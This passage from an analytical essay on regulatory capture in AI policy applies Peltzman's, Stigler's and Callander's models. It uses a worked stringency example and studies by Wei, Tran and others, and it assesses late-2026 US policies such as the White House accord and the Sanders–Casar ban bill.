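Peltzman concluded that regulators lean towards consumers when an industry grows, because there is more surplus to share out. Callander, of Stanford's business school, expects growth to make regulators favour the industry instead. Policymakers can learn some of a new technology's harms in a laboratory, but they learn most of them by watching people use it, which requires the industry to grow. As it grows, it gains employees, money and public sympathy. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may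 be strong enough to block it. Callander calls this a race and offers the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since it became the largest political contributor in the American elections of 2024.

He adds that the first firms in the market are the first to gain political power and can use it against competitors. If a newcomer has a better technical approach, the established firms can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers who foresee this will copy the existing approach, and the industry may never explore the alternatives.

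Callander proposes two sets of remedies. The first would stop market power from turning into political power by giving authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong. Legislators could create a new agency or assign the job clearly to an existing one, so that firms cannot shop around for the friendliest regulator. He accepts that the industry might capture the agency. The second would shape the industry so that no firm holds all the sources of power at once. For example, a law might separate the companies with the most money from those that employ many people and have a popular product. Whether the law regulates models or the applications built on them also affects how the industry divides. Callander hopes that rival firms would then reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby against each other. But he also reports earlier work with H. Li in which more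 market competition made it harder for policymakers to learn what firms know about possible harms, so splitting up the industry might weaken it without making firms more candid.

Gratton and Lee's model also casts some doubt on whether an agency can protect the rule. In it, a majority that dislikes what an expert agency does can repeal its mandate, so delegation changes nothing unless repeal takes more than a simple majority. Callander relies on a similar protection when he mentions the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority block most bills. On both accounts, the difficulty of repeal protects the rule, and the agency's expertise would not be enough.

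Callander builds on Olson's theory of interest groups and does not cite Peltzman, but the stringency example can represent both views. Suppose the industry has wealth W before any rule, and a rule of stringency s costs it 100s regardless of the industry's size, leaving W − 100s. The best stringency is then b²W / (100(a² + b²)).

| Change | Stringency |
|---|---|
| Starting point: W = 100, a = 2, b = 1 | 0.20 |
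| Wealth doubles | 0.40 |
| Wealth doubles and a rises to 3 | 0.20 |
| Wealth doubles and a rises to 4 | 0.12 |
| Wealth doubles, and so does the cost of the rule | 0.11 |
| Wealth, the cost of the rule and the harm it prevents all double | 0.20 |

Peltzman's result comes from holding *a* fixed. A richer industry withdraws less support for each dollar it loses, so the regulator takes more from it. In Callander's model, *a* rises with the industry's size. With these numbers, it has to rise from 2 to above 3 before the industry's growing power outweighs its growing wealth. That growing power also races against policymakers' learning, which would raise *b* in the meantime.

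The last two rows of the table show that in Peltzman's model, even with political power fixed, growth can loosen a rule if the cost of the rule grows with the industry and the harm it prevents does not. A rule that delays every product release costs more as sales increase, whereas a requirement to publish a safety report costs about the same. Someone who sees a rule loosen as the industry grows should check how its cost and the harm it prevents have changed before crediting Callander's explanation.

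A fair test would track a rule with roughly constant costs in two states where AI sales grew at the same rate but only one gained AI jobs and political donations. If political power is fixed, the rule should tighten in both states. If Callander is right, it should loosen or stall in the state where the industry gained political resources. Evidence of a new harm would offer another test, because policymakers in Callander's model may know exactly what they want to do and still be unable to do it. Higher lobbying spending would not distinguish the two accounts, since firms with more at stake have reason to spend more under both. Donations also cross state borders, so the comparison would be rough.

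Callander's claim that it may become too late to act needs separate support, because an industry that wins this kind of race can later lose its gains. American truckers defeated reform in 1970 but lost the same fight within a decade.

### Pressure from outside the industry

Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan (Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*), thinks most people who discuss capture focus on the wrong groups. He accepts that AI firms could influence a regulator but observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about groups whose incomes AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies. A central regulator of AI models would give them all a single place to apply pressure. They might, for instance, ask it to require a licensed human to review any AI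 output that competes with a professional's work.

An earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, describes how this could happen under SB 1047 as it then stood. The bill would have created an office to receive safety certificates from developers of very expensive models. Ball argued that if no catastrophes occurred, the office's staff would have little to do and would look for ways to prove their worth. If parents then began teaching their children at home with AI and public schools started to close, teachers' unions would press politicians to respond, and the office would be the only body with expertise in the models involved. It could question a developer's safety certificate, and grateful legislators could then give it more staff and wider powers.

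The stringency example can include these professions as a group that gains from strict rules. If their support rises with s in the same way as the public's and they have a weight of 1, stringency goes from 0.2 to 0.5, exactly as it did when the incident doubled b. To tell whether the incident or the professions' support caused the increase, an analyst has to read what the rule requires. Lawyers benefit far more from a duty to have a lawyer check legal answers than from a duty to test models for help with biological weapons.

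Readers of Hyperdimensional raised two objections. The first was that technology companies also have lobbyists, who would push the office to do nothing. Ball replied that this was ordinary regulatory capture, an equally serious risk, and quite likely because AI companies would have paid for the office's staff. The unions lost when SB 1047 was vetoed, which suggests that the objection has some force. The second was that if no agency exists when a scandal comes, politicians will panic and pass something worse. Ball agreed that this concern was reasonable but thought there were cheaper ways to prepare than a permanent agency.

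A better reply is that professions do not need an AI regulator to get what they want. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. The stated aims were to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). This supports Ball's view of the motive, though concern about vulnerable children was also among the aims. But no central AI agency was involved, and both chambers passed the ban unanimously, according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* (2025). The law firm Dechert lists similar restrictions in Nevada and Tennessee. Professions also have their own licensing boards, which resisted telemedicine for years and gave way only when the pandemic created heavy demand for it,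 according to a guest in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*.

Ball concedes that outside interests will press for favourable rules under any system, but he wants legislatures to settle these disputes because politicians would have to face the trade-off openly. The Illinois legislature settled one such dispute openly, and no member voted against the profession. That leaves his argument about scale. The Illinois law affects one use of AI in one state, whereas an agency with power over the models themselves could restrict every use at once. That danger depends on how much discretion the law gives the agency. The version of SB 1047 that Ball criticised would have let the office change the computing threshold that decided which modified models the bill covered. A law that fixed the threshold and limited the agency to named catastrophic harms would give the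 professions much less to lobby for.

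## Finding the AI-policy papers and testing a claim of capture

Few writers on AI policy set out a support function or derive predictions from one. Some use the same reasoning without naming Peltzman, so a reader who wants to know what researchers have found has to search for more than his name. The reader also has to check whether each paper uses his model, because some only mention him.

### Where to look

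A search for AI-policy papers that use Peltzman's model can start with the works that cite his 1976 article. The index EconPapers listed 327 of them in August 2025. An economics index will miss many papers on AI policy, though, because lawyers and computer scientists write much of the work. Google Scholar covers those fields better. Law reviews usually cite the article as "19 J.L. & Econ. 211", so searching a legal database for that string also helps.

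Other places to search are the preprint servers arXiv and SSRN, the National Bureau of Economic Research's volumes on the economics of AI, the journal *Public Choice*, and the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Searches should pair "artificial intelligence" with "Peltzman", "Stigler", "Becker", "interest group" and "political economy", because a search for Peltzman alone would miss papers such as Callander's article, which builds on Olson.

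"Regulatory capture" is another useful search term, although the GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that Stigler never used the phrase in his 1971 paper. More than 90 articles cited that paper in 2012 alone, so a search for Stigler needs narrowing by subject and date. Searching for the paper's title is safer than searching for its year, because some authors cite a 2003 reprint.

The reference lists of recent papers lead to newer work. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, cites two papers that a search for Peltzman might miss: *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, and *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge. Both appeared at computer science conferences.

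### Telling use from mention

A paper uses Peltzman's model if its decision-maker weighs support from one group against support from another and the author derives or tests something from that trade-off. A quick check is to remove the citation and see whether the argument changes. The next is to read the cited pages, because the 1976 article opens with a long description of other people's theories, and the citation may refer to one of those.

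Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the ordinary law of fraud, contract and injury can govern AI, and that statutes written for a new technology tend to favour its largest firms. Two of his footnotes cite pages 212–13 of Peltzman's article. One supports the claim that the costs of information and organisation keep a scattered public from matching an industry's pressure. The other supports the statement that regulation tends to arise when concentrated beneficiaries can mobilise and the public is unlikely to notice or resist the cost, and it quotes a sentence about lobbying costs rising faster than the size of the group that wants the transfer.

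In Peltzman's working paper, that sentence comes from a summary of Stigler's argument. On the first page, Peltzman says that he wrote the paper because he was dissatisfied with some of Stigler's conclusions, and that both men had since concluded that agencies "will not exclusively serve a single economic interest". Dickinson ends his discussion of capture by saying the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". That claim is a strong form of Stigler's view, and Peltzman's result contradicts it.

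Dickinson's main example fits Peltzman's model better. In 2018 a property developer funded a California ballot initiative on data privacy. Legislators feared that voters would approve it, so they rushed through their own bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lobbyists helped to soften. Dickinson accepts that the act still meaningfully expanded users' rights. The initiative had made it riskier for legislators to ignore voters, so they gave something to both voters and industry.

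Dickinson relies on Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for the claim that AI is especially open to capture because of rapid innovation, firms' information advantage over regulators, and the concentration of resources. In the stringency example, the information advantage and concentrated resources might raise the industry's weight. They would not show that the public's weight is zero, which the model requires for the industry to get everything it wants.

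Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, cite Peltzman, Stigler and a review of capture research by Ernesto Dal Bó to support the claim that AI firms have the means and motive to weaken a tax through exemptions, credits or a narrow tax base. Their argument would stand without Peltzman, so the citation counts only as a mention.

The AI-policy papers could have used more of Peltzman's model. The reasoning that predicts a regulated price below the monopoly level also predicts a tax below the rate that raises the most revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers purchase 100 − t units of computing when each unit is taxed at t. Revenue peaks at a tax of 50. Raising the tax from 49 to 50 brings in only 1 more in revenue but costs buyers 50.5, so a politician who counts votes would stop short of 50. The politician in the model also spares the payers whose opposition would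 do the most political damage. The model therefore predicts a moderate rate with some exemptions even when the taxed firms are the losing side, so an exemption in an AI tax does not by itself show that the industry captured the policy.

Tran and colleagues cite Peltzman once, for the view that regulators are arbiters who balance the demands of competing interests. This is a fair account of his result, but their study does not test it.

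### What a charge of capture has to prove

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reports that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complain that most claims of capture come without a rigorous attempt to establish cause. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), they set a stricter standard. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

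Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply a similar standard to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. An outcome counts as capture only if it is both contrary to the public interest and the result of industry influence through a particular channel, such as lobbying, hiring former officials or controlling the information that officials see.

Testing the first condition requires a measure of the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, some of which conflict. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statutes that Congress has passed. This works for an agency that enforces an existing law, but not when a legislature is writing its first AI law or when companies make voluntary promises without any statute. In those cases, the analyst has to choose a measure and state it before looking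 at the outcome.

Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The degree depends on what the analyst measures. In the base example of Peltzman's model, the regulator's price of 36.9 is 42 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the industry earns 67 percent of monopoly profit. Anyone who calls regulators "mostly captured" should say which measure they mean.

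The second condition is harder to meet. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter notes that researchers have offered evidence of correlation for several generations but still struggle to show that capture exists or how far it goes. A rule may match a company's wishes because the company persuaded the regulator, because both answered to the same voters, or because the company was right. Experts told Wei and colleagues that a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would exempt the company. This identifies a channel and a motive, but proving capture would also require showing that the lobbying changed the text and that the change harmed the public.

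### What researchers have found about AI

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had.

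| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, the form of capture that Stigler described. One of these experts thought that developers had no reason to do this yet because they had not commercialised their products successfully. Another thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason has since become much weaker. The second may still hold at the technical frontier, but it doesn't apply to small firms that adapt or deploy other companies'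 models.

The counts measure what experts believed early in 2024. The interviewer may have prompted some answers by showing them a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. Wei and colleagues also cite lobbying figures, which are firmer but cover less. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those at work in 2023. These figures measure effort, which may not reflect influence, because companies that are losing an argument also have reason to lobby harder.

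Tran and colleagues examined written evidence instead of opinions, using public comments on 40 federal dockets (the files for a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and compared groups while holding comment length constant.

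Business comments contained less technical material than those of every other type of organisation, though they should have contained the most if companies were overwhelming regulators with it. Government, university, civil society and trade-association comments cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who made 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society organisations and 10 were businesses.

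This is evidence against one form of capture through one channel. But trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so counting businesses alone understates what industry supplies. A company can also influence an official with private knowledge that has no published source. More importantly, many of the dockets never led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could measure what officials received but not what they did with it.

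Research on other subjects suggests how to fill that gap. Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules. When an agency cited a public comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect their rules in court. A researcher who counted citations of company comments in a final AI rule could therefore mistake a legal precaution for influence. A better test would be to compare the draft with the final text, and both with what each group requested.

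Legislators' votes would come closer to testing Peltzman's model, because legislators depend directly on political support. Researchers could test whether legislators with more AI jobs in their districts, or more donations from AI companies, vote for weaker rules than colleagues of the same party. They would need to account for bills that never reach a vote, since an industry may have the most influence when it blocks a bill in committee. Unanimous votes, like the one for the Illinois ban on AI therapy, would not show differences between legislators.

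### American federal policy in late 2026

In autumn 2026 some AI companies called for restraint in developing the technology, and critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture. The economists Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen rejected the charge on their blog, Marginal Revolution. Two policies under discussion at the time can be used to test it.

The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

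The second is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

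Stigler's theory predicts rules that the leading companies want, probably because the rules burden their rivals. The accord doesn't fit that prediction well so far, because signatories are expected to spend money while everyone else is free to ignore it, the opposite of a barrier to entry. A charge of capture needs a further step. The government might make the standards compulsory for small developers who cannot afford them, as a bootleggers-and-Baptists account would suggest, or it might treat the accord as a reason to pass nothing stronger. The second possibility deserves as much attention as the first, because Tran and colleagues credit Yew and Judge with showing how technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

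Peltzman's model predicts a rule between what the companies want and what the public wants. The stringency example, with an industry weight of 2 and a public weight of 1, shows why a mild measure might appeal to a politician. The best rule, at a stringency of 0.2, gains 2.4 units of support over having no rule. A rule at 0.05 is a quarter as stringent but gains 1.7 units, almost three-quarters as much. The square roots exaggerate this effect, but it holds in a weaker form for any politician who gets diminishing returns in support from both sides.

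In the same example, a ban beats having no rule only if the public has more weight than the industry, and it never beats the best intermediate rule. The model therefore predicts that Congress will reject the bill as written or narrow it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This is consistent with the model, but sponsors of ambitious bills often settle for something easier to pass.

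On a public-interest account, the government acts because AI could harm people who have no say in its development. Politicians need not be selfless for this to happen, because advocacy groups can press for protection. ProMarket reports that Peltzman has admitted Stigler's theory has no place for such groups, and gives Greenpeace and the Sierra Club as examples from environmental policy. On this account, the rules should cover every developer whose models are dangerous, whether or not it signed the accord, and a ban should pass only if the danger outweighs the benefits people would lose.

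| What to check | Stigler | Peltzman | Public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Rivals, at least as heavily as the leaders | Most firms, with relief where opposition would cost most support | Any firm whose models pose the danger |
| Strictness of the standards | Close to what the leaders already do | More than the leaders want, less than the public wants | In proportion to the risk |
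| What leads to a change | The leaders' wishes | Public alarm, or a change in industry profits | New evidence of harm |

The accord's existence fits all three accounts. The minimum standards will be more informative, especially if the drafts become public. If officials proposed something stricter but the final text copies the signatories' existing practices, and records show that the companies asked for the change, that would be good evidence that they influenced the standards. The analyst would still have to show that the stricter version was better for the public. If the standards cost the signatories money and exempt small developers, Stigler's version looks wrong, but Peltzman's and the public-interest account would still fit.

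To separate those two, an analyst needs a case where political conditions changed but the known danger did not, or the reverse. Suppose a widely reported incident alarms voters but teaches safety researchers nothing new. Peltzman's model predicts tighter standards, while a government that followed only the evidence would leave them unchanged. A technical finding that alarms researchers but gets no public attention would reverse the predictions.

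It will also matter who chooses and pays the auditors, whether they publish their findings, and what the companies request in private. Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's public call for restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it wants from a rule, whether someone cites it to prove capture or good faith.

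In early December 2026 the charge of capture remains unproved and is premature. The companies plainly have access to the White House, but nobody can yet compare the standards with what the public needed or trace a harmful change to a company's request. Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate.
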